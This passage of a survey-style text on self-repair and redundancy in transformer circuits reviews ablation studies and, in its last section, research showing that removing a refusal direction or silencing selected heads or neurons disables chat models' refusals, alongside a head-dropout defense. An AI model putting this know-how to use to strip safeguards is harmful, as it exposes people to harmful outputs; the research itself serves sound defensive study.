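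In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten heads that contributed most led to 0.97 logits of repair. Reduced suppression accounted for 0.32 and the other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. Normalisation's share is smaller than Rushing and Nanda's estimate suggests, perhaps partly because Gupta and colleagues measured the margin between two names. That margin was only about 4.5 logits, while a single word's logit can be much larger, so rescaling had less to enlarge.

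The balance also depends on model size. Gupta and colleagues removed similar contributions from six Pythia models, all trained on the same text in the same order. They then repeated the ablations while holding the main backup heads, with or without the suppressing heads, at their original outputs. A negative fall means the margin rose.

| Parameters | Contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall with backups held fixed | Fall with backups and suppressors held fixed |
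|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models repaired all of the damage, while the largest repaired about a third, partly because larger models have less suppression to release. Suppression lowered the margin by about 1.1 logits in the intact 410-million-parameter model, compared with 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model.

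The larger models still have useful backups. When these were held fixed in the 12-billion-parameter model, the margin fell by a further 0.30 logits. When the suppressors were held fixed as well, the margin in each of the three largest models fell by more than the contribution removed, so the ablation must also have disrupted other components. This disruption partly cancels the repair, making the backups look weaker than they are.

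These differences also show why comparing unmatched models reveals little about dropout, because size alone can determine whether repair is complete or modest within one model family.

### Self-repair as a fixed response

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was too noisy to have a single clear explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that later components respond in fixed proportion to an earlier signal, whether or not anyone has removed it, and that ablation only reveals this response.

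Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

Instead of deleting the core signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied its strength. Let m be the midpoint of a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and let Δ be its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. Setting the neuron to a value v gives the dose

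λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict.

On this scale, ordinary ablations can reverse or amplify a neuron's signal instead of removing it. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and +2 on the false statement, which doubles the normal signal. Setting the neuron to its average of 4 gives a dose of 0 on both.

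Other pairs have different activations, so the same ablation gives each pair a different dose. When a pair's two activations are close together, Δ is small, so the dose is especially large. This variation could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later unit supported the correct verdict. They replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, when the core has the same dose there, and recorded the fall in the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. They found that this contribution approximately follows a straight line between doses of −1 and 1:

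E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ is the strength of its response to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if it is positive. The table gives the contributions of three neurons in the Mistral model, calculated from their fitted lines.

| Neuron | γ | Normal core signal (λ = 1) | Neutral (λ = 0) | Reversed (λ = −1) |
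|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight in layer 31 | −0.40 | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.01 |
| Counterweight in layer 24 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Relay in layer 24 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The counterweight in layer 31 opposes the verdict in the intact model and opposes it less as the core signal weakens, so it behaves like released suppression. The counterweight in layer 24 contributes almost nothing until the core signal weakens, so it behaves like a backup. The same equation describes both, but in the intact model, support from other sources happens to cancel the layer 24 neuron's opposition to the core signal.

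The study covered 81 units that could receive the core's signal. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights were linked to words about truth or falsehood.

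If backups switched on only after a loss, their contributions should stay flat until the core signal fell below some level and then rise. To test this, Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to measurements at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then checked them at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of a unit's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Curves fitted the new points better than the lines did, so the response isn't exactly linear. Beyond full reversal, most units levelled off.

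Units whose incoming weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to respond more strongly, as measured by their slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 within each model. This supports the view that the coupling exists before any intervention, although alignment predicted the units' contributions in the intact model about as well as it predicted their slopes.

Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether the final normalisation could explain the response. If rescaling by a factor g were the only change, a contribution of E would change by (g − 1)E. For one Qwen neuron, E was −2.86 and g fell to 0.89 at an extreme dose, so rescaling predicts a change of 0.31, but the actual change was 6.94. Rescaling therefore accounts for 4.5% of the change, the largest share in an audit of one neuron in each of three models. All three neurons also switched from opposition to support, which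 rescaling cannot cause because g is always positive.

The 4.5% ceiling is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of roughly 30%, because deleting a component tends to shorten the running total, while replacing its signal with the opposite one may not. Ahmad and colleagues say that their audit's findings do not apply to deletion.

In GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and three did not. All seven that followed it were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup in this circuit is the release of a coupling that was already active, which fits the gradual handover that Gong and colleagues observed.

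The claim that compensation is "already present" needs some care, because a trained network's fixed weights already determine its response to any ablation. A linear response over a small range is also unsurprising, since almost any smooth function looks linear over a small enough range. The stronger finding is that the response stays nearly linear across the range of normal activations, with no sign of a switch. The main evidence comes from true-or-false verdicts read at a single word, and we don't yet know how well the law describes other tasks.

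### Why training might produce self-repair

McGrath and colleagues suggest that backups could be useful during training, although they seem to waste capacity because a language model never undergoes ablation in normal use. If training updates occasionally break a component accidentally, a model that can tolerate the loss has an advantage, much as it would with dropout. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture. One could test it by tracking components during training to see whether such failures happen and whether backups become stronger afterwards.

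Suppression may have a purpose other than self-repair. Wang and colleagues speculate that negative name movers prevent overconfidence, which leads to high loss when the model is wrong. Gupta and colleagues found that in the four smaller Pythia models, the margin rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell. In the two largest, it was highest at the output. During training, suppression broadly grew and shrank with this overshoot. If suppression develops to correct the overshoot, its release after an ablation is a side effect. However, the evidence is only correlational, since Gupta and colleagues didn't manipulate either quantity.

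Another explanation, which Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, is that layers refine the answer step by step. Each layer corrects what is still wrong in the running total, so several heads may be able to make the same correction. The first of these heads usually makes it and leaves little for the others to correct. When that head is ablated, the error remains and a later head corrects it.

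Several observations support this. Backup name movers copy names in some ordinary text, so they do more than replace other heads. They also start copying names when they receive the input that the earlier name movers normally get. Some heads become less active when an experimenter adds the heads' own output to their input, as expected if that output signals that the task is done.

Other evidence is less favourable. Rushing and Nanda report, anecdotally, that heads with more basic functions, such as finding the previous word, don't seem to have backups. Gupta and colleagues also removed the main heads' output from the input of selected backup heads, while leaving it in place for every other component, and the backups hardly responded. The backups therefore cannot simply be detecting the loss directly from the main heads' output, although other components might pass on that information.

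McGrath and colleagues mention superposition as another possible cause but do not explain how it would produce self-repair. Later components might subtract the interference between overlapping features and stop when the source of that interference disappears. If so, dropout might weaken this kind of self-repair, because it tends to reduce superposition in toy models, as *Superposition and Dropout* also found.

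Residual connections let a layer's input bypass the layer and join its output. This makes a network more tolerant of damage. *Advancing System Performance with Redundancy* (2018) argues that these connections turn a deep network into a redundant system. In a network with three layers, a signal can pass through or bypass each one, which gives eight paths. Removing one layer leaves four.

Such a network can also recover from damaged inputs without being trained on them. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers only on intact number sequences, but the models could often predict the right number when part of a sequence was corrupted. The recovery built up in the running total over several layers, and ablating all the heads in any one layer had little effect on average.

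When a component is removed, residual connections keep the rest of the signal available to later layers, but self-repair also requires those layers to change their output in response, or the final normalisation to rescale what is left. If a component adds 5 to a logit and nothing else changes, removing it lowers the logit by 5, however many other paths remain.

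## What redundancy does to ablation experiments

If other components carry the same signal as an ablated one or take over its role, the ablation may hardly change the model's behaviour, even if the intact model relied heavily on that component. Two small circuits show how this happens and which extra measurements reveal it.

### Two units, either or both

Suppose a model's output is 1 when it succeeds at a task and 0 when it fails. Two units, A and B, are both on. In an OR circuit, the output is 1 if at least one unit is on. In an AND circuit, it is 1 only if both are on. In a SUM circuit, each unit that is on adds ½ to the output.

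A unit's single effect is how much the output falls when an experimenter removes that unit alone. The joint effect is how much the output falls when the experimenter removes both units. The interaction is the joint effect minus the two single effects. It is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the OR circuit and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the AND circuit.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit, averages the damage from removing a unit over every possible order of removal. In the OR circuit, the damage from removing A is 0 if B is still on and 1 if B is already off, so A's Shapley value is ½. In the AND circuit, the damage is 1 if B is still on and 0 if B is already off, so the value is again ½.

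| Circuit | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction | Turn A back on after removing both | Shapley value of each unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | ½ |
| SUM | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Removing one unit at a time would suggest that neither unit matters in the OR circuit and that each is responsible for the whole output in the AND circuit. Shapley values avoid both mistakes, but they are the same for all three circuits. With two units, the Shapley value is the average of the effect of removing a unit and the effect of turning it back on when both are off, so reporting those two numbers separately is more informative.

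If three units form an OR circuit, removing any two of them changes nothing, so testing every pair would also miss them. For the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, testing every pair would take 10,296 ablations, and testing every set of three would take 487,344.

Units that carry the same information can behave like an AND circuit under ablation, rather than an OR circuit. In the earlier example, two units hold the same bit, but the next layer responds only to a total above 1.5, so removing either unit breaks the output.

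### Necessary, sufficient or in use

Researchers use ablations to support three claims about a component. It is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, sufficient if it can produce the behaviour when the alternatives are missing, and in use if it contributes to the behaviour in the intact model. The units of the OR and AND circuits are all in use, but each OR unit is sufficient and not necessary, while each AND unit is necessary and not sufficient.

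Now suppose that B switches on only when A is missing. B is then a pure backup, sufficient on its own but unused while A is on. Removing either one has an effect of 0, and removing both has an effect of 1, as in the OR circuit, so removals alone cannot show whether the intact model uses B. An experimenter also has to measure what B contributes while A is on.

Real models can also make heavy use of components and still do almost as well without them. Gong and colleagues found that the three main name mover heads in GPT-2 Small directly contribute 2.52 logits to the margin between the two names, but that removing them lowers the margin by only 0.28.

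Philosophers of causation call this problem redundant causation. *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* (Andreas and Günther) describes a simple account on which C causes E if both happen and E would not have happened without C. In a standard counterexample, called overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a window at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The window would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so the account implies that neither rock was a cause. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the window a moment later, the case is called preemption.

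*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies both ideas to neural networks. The OR circuit is a case of overdetermination, while backup heads and the Hydra effect are cases of preemption. Mueller says that in preemption, an ordinary ablation would find the main component but miss its backup. That is true only if the backup makes up for only part of the loss, because if it makes up for all of it, removing the main component doesn't change the output either.

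At the time, no one had found components in a large language model that were fully overdetermined in this way. Mueller points out that several causes of the same effect usually add up, so each has a measurable share. However, that share can be very small if the effect levels off. Suppose a later unit outputs tanh(A + B) and both A and B are 2. The output is 0.999 with both units and 0.964 with one, so removing either unit lowers it by less than 0.04, while removing both lowers it by 0.999. A researcher who keeps only components with individual effects above 0.05 would discard both.

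Mueller objects to accepting a few missing components to keep the search manageable, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the search would then miss those kinds systematically. Mueller proposes injecting a high activation into a component when it is inactive, as well as ablating it when it is active. More varied test prompts also help. For example, a unit that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms may both promote the names of countries, and so look redundant on a narrow set of prompts but differ on others.

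Injecting a signal tests sufficiency, and some philosophers define causes similarly. In *Actual Causation*, Andreas and Günther (2022) require that the effect will occur if the cause does, once we set aside what we know about whether the effect occurs. Each of the two rocks passes this test.

### Removing a signal and restoring it

Researchers often compare a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, with an altered one, which does not. In noising, they run the clean prompt but give one component the activation it has on the altered prompt. In denoising, they run the altered prompt but give one component the activation it has on the clean prompt. Noising corresponds to removing a unit from the toy circuits, and denoising corresponds to turning one back on.

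Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, showed that noising can find all the connections in an AND circuit but not all those in an OR circuit, while denoising does the reverse. Many automated searches noise connections one at a time and discard those that hardly affect the output. In an OR circuit, where either A or B is enough to produce the output, such a search discards whichever it tests first and keeps the other. The resulting circuit is faithful, meaning that it reproduces the behaviour on its own, but it leaves out half of the mechanism.

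Chen and colleagues used both methods on GPT-2 Small's indirect-object task. They classed a connection as OR if only denoising found it, AND if only noising did, and SUM if both did. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection had little effect, while removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. For SUM connections, removing two was much worse than removing one. Almost all OR connections came from heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups. The sorting misclassifies some SUM connections unless both searches return about the same number of connections.

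Removing circuits found by the combined search damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, even though the two kinds were about equally faithful. Faithfulness is therefore a poor guide to whether a circuit includes all the copies.

Real components are rarely pure OR or AND. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive a general relation by treating one component as A and everything that bypasses it as B. With the interaction defined as above,

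noising effect = denoising effect − interaction

For the OR circuit this is 0 = 1 − 1, and for the AND circuit it is 1 = 0 + 1. In GPT-2 Small, the backup name movers have low noising scores because of OR-like interactions. Denoising has the opposite weakness. The heads that detect a repeated name have denoising scores of almost zero, because their output matters only when other heads are also active.

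The choice of altered prompt determines how much the two rankings differ. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, their rank correlation was 0.92 when the altered prompt swapped the two names and 0.51 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, it was only 0.15 with unrelated names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction is at most the product of the change in the component's output, the change in what bypasses it, and the maximum curvature of the later layers' response. An altered prompt similar to the original keeps both changes small, but it also tests the model against only a small disturbance.

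Some benchmarks for circuit discovery use small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, so that the correct circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interactions in 99 of 129 such programs, so a search method could do well on them without having to find a backup component.

### What replaces the missing activation

An experimenter can replace a component's output with zero, its average, its value on another input, or an optimised constant, which is the fixed value that does the least damage. Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed using the optimised constant in 2024.

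The table gives the average squared error in two examples. In one, a unit's activation has mean 4 and variance 1, and the next layer should pass it on unchanged. In the other, the activation is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the next layer should output its square.

| Replacement | Mean 4, output should equal the activation | −1 or 1, output should equal the square |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 17 | 1 |
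| Average | 1 | 1 |
| Value on a random input | 2 | 0 |
| Best constant | 1 | 0 |

In the first example, zeroing the unit does 17 points of damage, 16 of which come from losing its constant part, which carries no information about the input. Zeroing one of the nearly constant massive activations described earlier has the same problem. In the second example, the average is a value the unit never takes. Mueller mentions a similar case, in which the joint activations of two neurons lie on a circle, so their average is the empty centre.

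A value from another input is realistic for the component, but it may conflict with the other activations or provide evidence for a wrong answer. The dose experiments in the previous section showed that a replacement can even reverse a signal. Replacing the activation with the best constant minimizes the damage from unfamiliar values, so it comes closest to measuring how much the model depends on the varying part of the signal.

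Dropout sets units to zero throughout training, so the network's later layers adapt to zeroed units. Without dropout, a given unit may never output zero during training, although ReLU units often do. If zeroing units does more damage to the network trained without dropout, that network may have fewer copies of the same information, or its later layers may respond badly to an unfamiliar value.

Dropout also favors average activations near zero. At a rate of 50%, the variance of its noise equals the squared activation, which averages 17 for the unit with mean 4 and variance 1. If the unit transmits only the variable part and the next layer's bias supplies the constant 4, the noise variance falls to 1. Zeroing the unit then has the same effect as replacing its activation with the average. This could explain some of the robustness that Proca and colleagues found when they zeroed units in networks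 trained with dropout. Repeating the test with averages and with activations from other inputs in place of zeros would show how much of that robustness comes from copies.

Training with dropout does not prepare a language model for the zeroing of an entire attention head, because dropout usually zeroes only scattered values in a block's output.

### Removing the main components first

If a backup matters only when the main components are missing, one can find it by removing those components first and then testing the rest. Gong and colleagues' version of this method, conditional co-ablation, requires a known set S of main components and ranks every other component by how much its importance grows when S is removed.

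Let z be the intact model's list of logits, z₍ᵤ₎ the list without component u, z₍S₎ the list without S, and z₍S,u₎ the list without either. The effects of removing u before and after S are

δ₁ = z − z₍ᵤ₎

δ₂ = z₍S₎ − z₍S,u₎

To turn a list of changes v into a single number, the method uses their variance, weighted by the probability pᵢ that the intact model gives each word:

E(v) = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢvᵢ

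After averaging over prompts, the score of u is

E(δ₂) − E(δ₁)

Suppose only two words are possible, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If removing u lowers the first word's logit by 0.2 while S is present, E is 0.0036. If removing u lowers that logit by 1 once S has been removed, E is 0.09, so the score is about 0.086. If removing u lowered both logits by 1, E would be 0, because the probabilities would not change.

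The method needs two runs over the test prompts for each candidate, plus one with only S removed. For 141 candidate heads, that is 283 runs, compared with 567 for testing each candidate together with each of three main heads. It also detects interactions that pairwise tests miss, because δ₂ − δ₁ equals the sum of u's interactions with every subset of S. A backup that responds only when all three main heads are missing would therefore still get a high score.

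Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are invisible to ordinary scores. Let q be 1 when S is present and 0 when it is missing. Let b be the activation of a backup and n that of an irrelevant unit, both equal to 1. The logits are

base + [q + (1 − q)b]w

where w is the contribution that the task needs. For values of 0 and 1, the expression in brackets is the OR circuit. While q is 1, it equals 1 whatever b is, so removing the backup has no effect and the slope of the output with respect to b is zero. The irrelevant unit does not appear in the formula, so its effect and slope are also zero. The two units have the same activation as well. No score based only on a unit's activation, slope and single effect can therefore separate them. Once S is gone, the expression equals b. Removing the backup now removes w, while removing the irrelevant unit still changes nothing.

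On the indirect-object task, Gong and colleagues took the three main name movers as S and tested whether conditional co-ablation ranked the eight known backups above the other 133 heads. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, while the best standard method that uses only the intact model, a gradient-based one, scored 0.665. Measuring importance only after removing S gave 0.758, so much of the gain comes from comparing importance before and after the removal. When S was instead a random set of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the average AUC was about 0.40.

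Despite the AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight known backups were among the top eight heads, and about six were in the top 20. The reference labels also favour the method, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built another reference set without removing anything, choosing five heads that attend to and copy the right name but contribute little to the intact model's output. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this set and single ablation scored 0.444, although choosing weak contributors puts single ablation at a disadvantage.

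Other measurements of the intact model can find backups, because the proof covers only certain kinds of information. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name gave an AUC of 0.96, but this requires knowing what to look for. Ranking them by how closely their activity follows that of the main name movers gave 0.93.

A joint ablation shows the OR-like structure directly.

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects on the margin | Joint effect |
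|---|---|---|
| 3 main name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group of heads lowers the margin by about 0.3, but removing both lowers it by 1.30, so the interaction between the groups is about 0.72. With both groups removed, nearly half of the original margin of 2.57 remains, so these 11 heads are not the whole mechanism.

A complete circuit should react to damage as the full model does. To test this, Gong and colleagues kept the heads in a circuit active, set all other heads to their average outputs and measured how much the margin fell when they removed the main name movers. The circuit's incompleteness is the difference between this fall and the fall in the full model. It was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups, 0.24 when they added the eight heads with the highest scores and 0.50 when they added random heads instead. It was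 0.30 for the circuit that Wang and colleagues documented.

Low incompleteness does not prove that the added heads are the right ones. Eight heads chosen solely by their importance after the removal reduced incompleteness further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a known backup. Ablating these eight together with the main name movers also changed the output quite differently from ablating the known backups.

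The evidence outside GPT-2 Small is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with the share of the repair that each head performed in twelve tests, covering four kinds of main head. The correlation was positive in eleven tests but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, they used the heads that continue repeated sequences as the main heads. In every model, removing the ten heads that the method chose, along with the main ones, did more damage than removing ten random heads. In three models, however, removing the next strongest heads of the same type did even more damage.

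### Dormant backups and permanent responses

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant, whereas Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation is always present and that ablation only reveals it. Both can be right, because the first description concerns a component's effect on the output and the second concerns its response to earlier components. In the proof, the backup contributes (1 − q)bw, which is zero in the intact model, where q = 1, and rises linearly as q falls to 0. The backup is therefore dormant in the intact model, even though the rule for its response is the same at every value of q.

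The backups in GPT-2 Small already contribute 0.57 logits before anything is removed. Gong and colleagues also weakened the main name movers in steps, which tests whether the backups switch on suddenly.

| Reduction in the main heads' output | Size of the backups' output, relative to intact | Further fall in margin when a backup goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 |
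| 75% | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 0.104 |

Both measures rise in almost equal steps, as expected if the response is permanent. But these are averages over eight heads, and could hide individual heads that switch on at different points. For anyone searching for backups, whether they respond permanently or switch on matters less than the size of their effect in the intact model. A component with a permanent response still looks unimportant if its effect there is close to zero.

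### A search that found no backup

Some behaviours appear to have no strong backup. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four models predict whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" suggests an inanimate cause. They ranked connections by estimated importance and took the smallest set that restored at least 85% of the difference between such sentences. This required 1.7% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B.

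When Punzo and colleagues ablated only the 20 top-ranked connections, less than 10% of the difference remained in every model. At least 58% remained when they ablated any of the other sets of 20 they tried, all from the top 200. They then deleted the whole circuit and repeated the search on what was left. The best new circuit restored at most 0.04% of the difference. When they deleted only the top 20 connections, the best new circuit restored between 1.6% and 5.6%.

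This is good evidence against a compact second circuit that could do the whole task. Punzo and colleagues caution that it does not rule out redundancy spread over many connections, or a backup that a different search would find. The top-ranked connections also include the one that carries the input to the first feed-forward layer, which prepares information about the verb for later layers. If every backup for the later steps depends on this connection, deleting it disables them all. The model could therefore have backups for later steps even though it has none for this one.

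The ablation was also harsher than removal because it gave each connection the value from the opposite sentence. A backup would have had to outweigh evidence for the wrong answer. Repeating the test with neutral replacements, and deleting only late connections, would give later backups a better chance to appear.

### Components that every task needs

A large ablation effect can be misleading too, because a component may be necessary for nearly everything the model does. Li and Subramani (2026) examined this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using six tasks and five models. For each example, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated importance. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples. They did this for attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and separately for individual neurons.

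They defined necessity relative to a random set with the same number and types of components:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit)/normal accuracy

If a model scores 80% normally, 60% without the random set and 20% without the circuit, necessity is 0.5. Without the control, one would attribute the whole 60-point fall to the circuit, although removing a random set of the same size lowers accuracy by 20 points. Necessity was clearly positive for most tasks but low for Boolean logic, even though the same components recurred across examples. Low necessity could mean that the circuit is irrelevant or that it has a backup, and this test does not distinguish between the two.

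To measure specificity, they compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage from removing the other tasks' circuits. For circuits of heads and blocks, the difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of estimating importance and 5.4 with another. Circuits of neurons were more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied more from one example to the next. The neurons shared across a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of each example's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and blocks.

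Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions whether they replaced activations with zeros or with averages. The choice of method for estimating importance mattered much more. For the same task, the circuits of heads and blocks found by two methods shared only 23% of their combined components, while circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks shared 56%. Redundancy might contribute to the disagreement between methods, since each could find a different set of components sufficient for the task, but Li and Subramani did not test this. Errors in the importance estimates could also make the methods disagree.

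### What a careful study should report

An ablation study should state which claim it makes about a component and report the measurement that bears on it.

| Claim | Measurement | How redundancy can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The component is necessary | Fall in performance when it is missing and later components can respond | A backup hides a component that the intact model uses |
| The component is sufficient | Recovery when it is restored and the alternatives are missing | A pure backup passes although the intact model doesn't use it |
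| The intact model uses the component | Its direct effect, and the fall in performance when later components cannot respond | Later suppression may cancel a large direct effect |
| The circuit is complete | Whether it reacts to further ablations as the full model does | A faithful circuit can leave out every spare copy |

The study should also report exactly what replaced the missing activations, and repeat the main result with at least one other replacement. This matters most when comparing networks trained with and without dropout. The choice of replacement made little difference to the search by Gong and colleagues, which had an AUC between 0.94 and 0.97 with zeros, averages, values from other inputs and random noise. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time was more sensitive to the choice, with an AUC between 0.60 and 0.75.

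When several components seem to do the same job, the effect of ablating them together is worth reporting alongside the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. Ablating random sets of the same size and type shows how much damage any such removal would do, and testing on unrelated tasks shows whether the damage is specific. Effects on individual prompts are also worth reporting, because an average can hide a backup that works on half of them.

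Researchers who claim that a behaviour has no backup should describe how they searched for one after removing the main components, and how large a backup they could have missed. Such a search needn't take long. On a single graphics processor, Gong and colleagues used 48 prompts to score every attention head in about six seconds for GPT-2 Small and six minutes for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

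## Refusal and other safety behaviour, concentrated or spread out

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can ablate parts of it, so it matters whether refusal depends on a few components or survives their loss. Researchers have looked for the parts responsible, and some now use dropout and ablation during training so that refusal has backups.

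### Where refusal sits

The best-known evidence that refusal is concentrated comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they compared chat models' average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction in activation space. When they removed the part of the activations along this direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to answer them. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

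Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, repeated the removal in four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The share of harmful requests the models answered rose from at most 2.5% to 60–92%.

A single direction can involve many units. Suppose 1,000 units each hold a copy of the same signal. Their activations rise and fall together, so they vary along one direction. Silencing ten units leaves 990 copies, but removing the direction deletes all 1,000. Copying a signal across many units therefore protects it when some units are lost, but not when its direction is removed.

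Refusal also appears to be concentrated in a small share of attention heads and neurons, with some exceptions. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranked the heads of four models by how much they add along the refusal direction. Silencing a moderate number of the top heads made harmful replies much more common. In one example, Llama 3 8B gave a detailed harmful answer after losing 50 of its 1,024 heads. With about 200 heads silenced, replies became very short or incoherent, so some of the damage is not specific to refusal.

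The top heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, whereas an earlier study found the heads that matter for safety mainly in early layers. The ranking could explain the disagreement, because it measures a head's direct contribution to the refusal direction. It would miss an early head that detects harmful wording and affects refusal only through later heads.

Coalson and Hong cite earlier work in which silencing between 0.2% and 3% of neurons removed nearly all refusals. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) also found that few neurons are responsible for safe behaviour, and that they overlap heavily with those responsible for helpfulness.

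However, the result depends on the model and on how researchers choose the neurons. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, silenced the 3,700 feed-forward neurons ranked most important for refusal, then gave each model 313 harmful requests. Harmful answers rose from 14 to 279 in Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 530,000 feed-forward neurons, but only from 0 to 62 in Gemma-7B. With a different ranking, silencing the same number of neurons led to 87 harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 303 from Llama 3.2 3B. Removing the refusal direction reversed the order, with 299 from Qwen and 133 from Llama.

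### Several directions without a backup

Refusal also involves more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for cones, which are sets of directions made by mixing a few basic directions in non-negative amounts. In all the models they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal.

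*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unclear requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the rest. But adding any of these directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, with much the same trade-off between the two. The paper attributes this to a shared core of features, with other features mainly shaping the style of each kind of refusal.

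Recognising harm and refusing may also be separate steps. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and others that found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Some prompts suppress refusal while the model's activations still represent the request as harmful.

Coalson and Hong point out that removing one of several refusal directions is enough to disable refusal, so having several directions does not necessarily mean that refusal has backups. A threshold could produce this result, as it did for the two copies that the next layer needed together. If four directions each contribute 0.3 and the model refuses only when the total exceeds 1, losing any one of them lowers the total to 0.9 and disables refusal.

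### Dropping whole attention heads

Huang and colleagues tried to spread refusal out with dropout. When the model trains on a harmful request, their method turns off each attention head with probability 50% and rescales the others. The model learns to give its usual refusal with whichever heads remain. On harmless requests, all heads stay on and the model learns to reproduce its original answers, so the training pushes only refusal to spread across heads.

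Unlike ordinary dropout in transformers, this method removes entire heads for the whole input, as an ablation would.

After this training, harmful replies increased much more gradually as Huang and colleagues silenced more heads. The models also resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) better. The original models had given harmful replies to four types of jailbreak 38% to 100% of the time. The rate fell to 4% or less in most cases, although Qwen2-7B still gave harmful replies to 21% of prompts of one type and 8% of another.

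The side effects were small. Across seven tests of general ability, the largest fall for any model was 2.5 percentage points. The refusal rate for harmless requests that look harmful rose or fell by less than 2.5 points.

These comparisons are with the original models, so they do not separate the effect of head dropout from that of the extra training on refusals. The extra training might make a model more robust even with every head switched on.

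### Silencing the neurons that matter most

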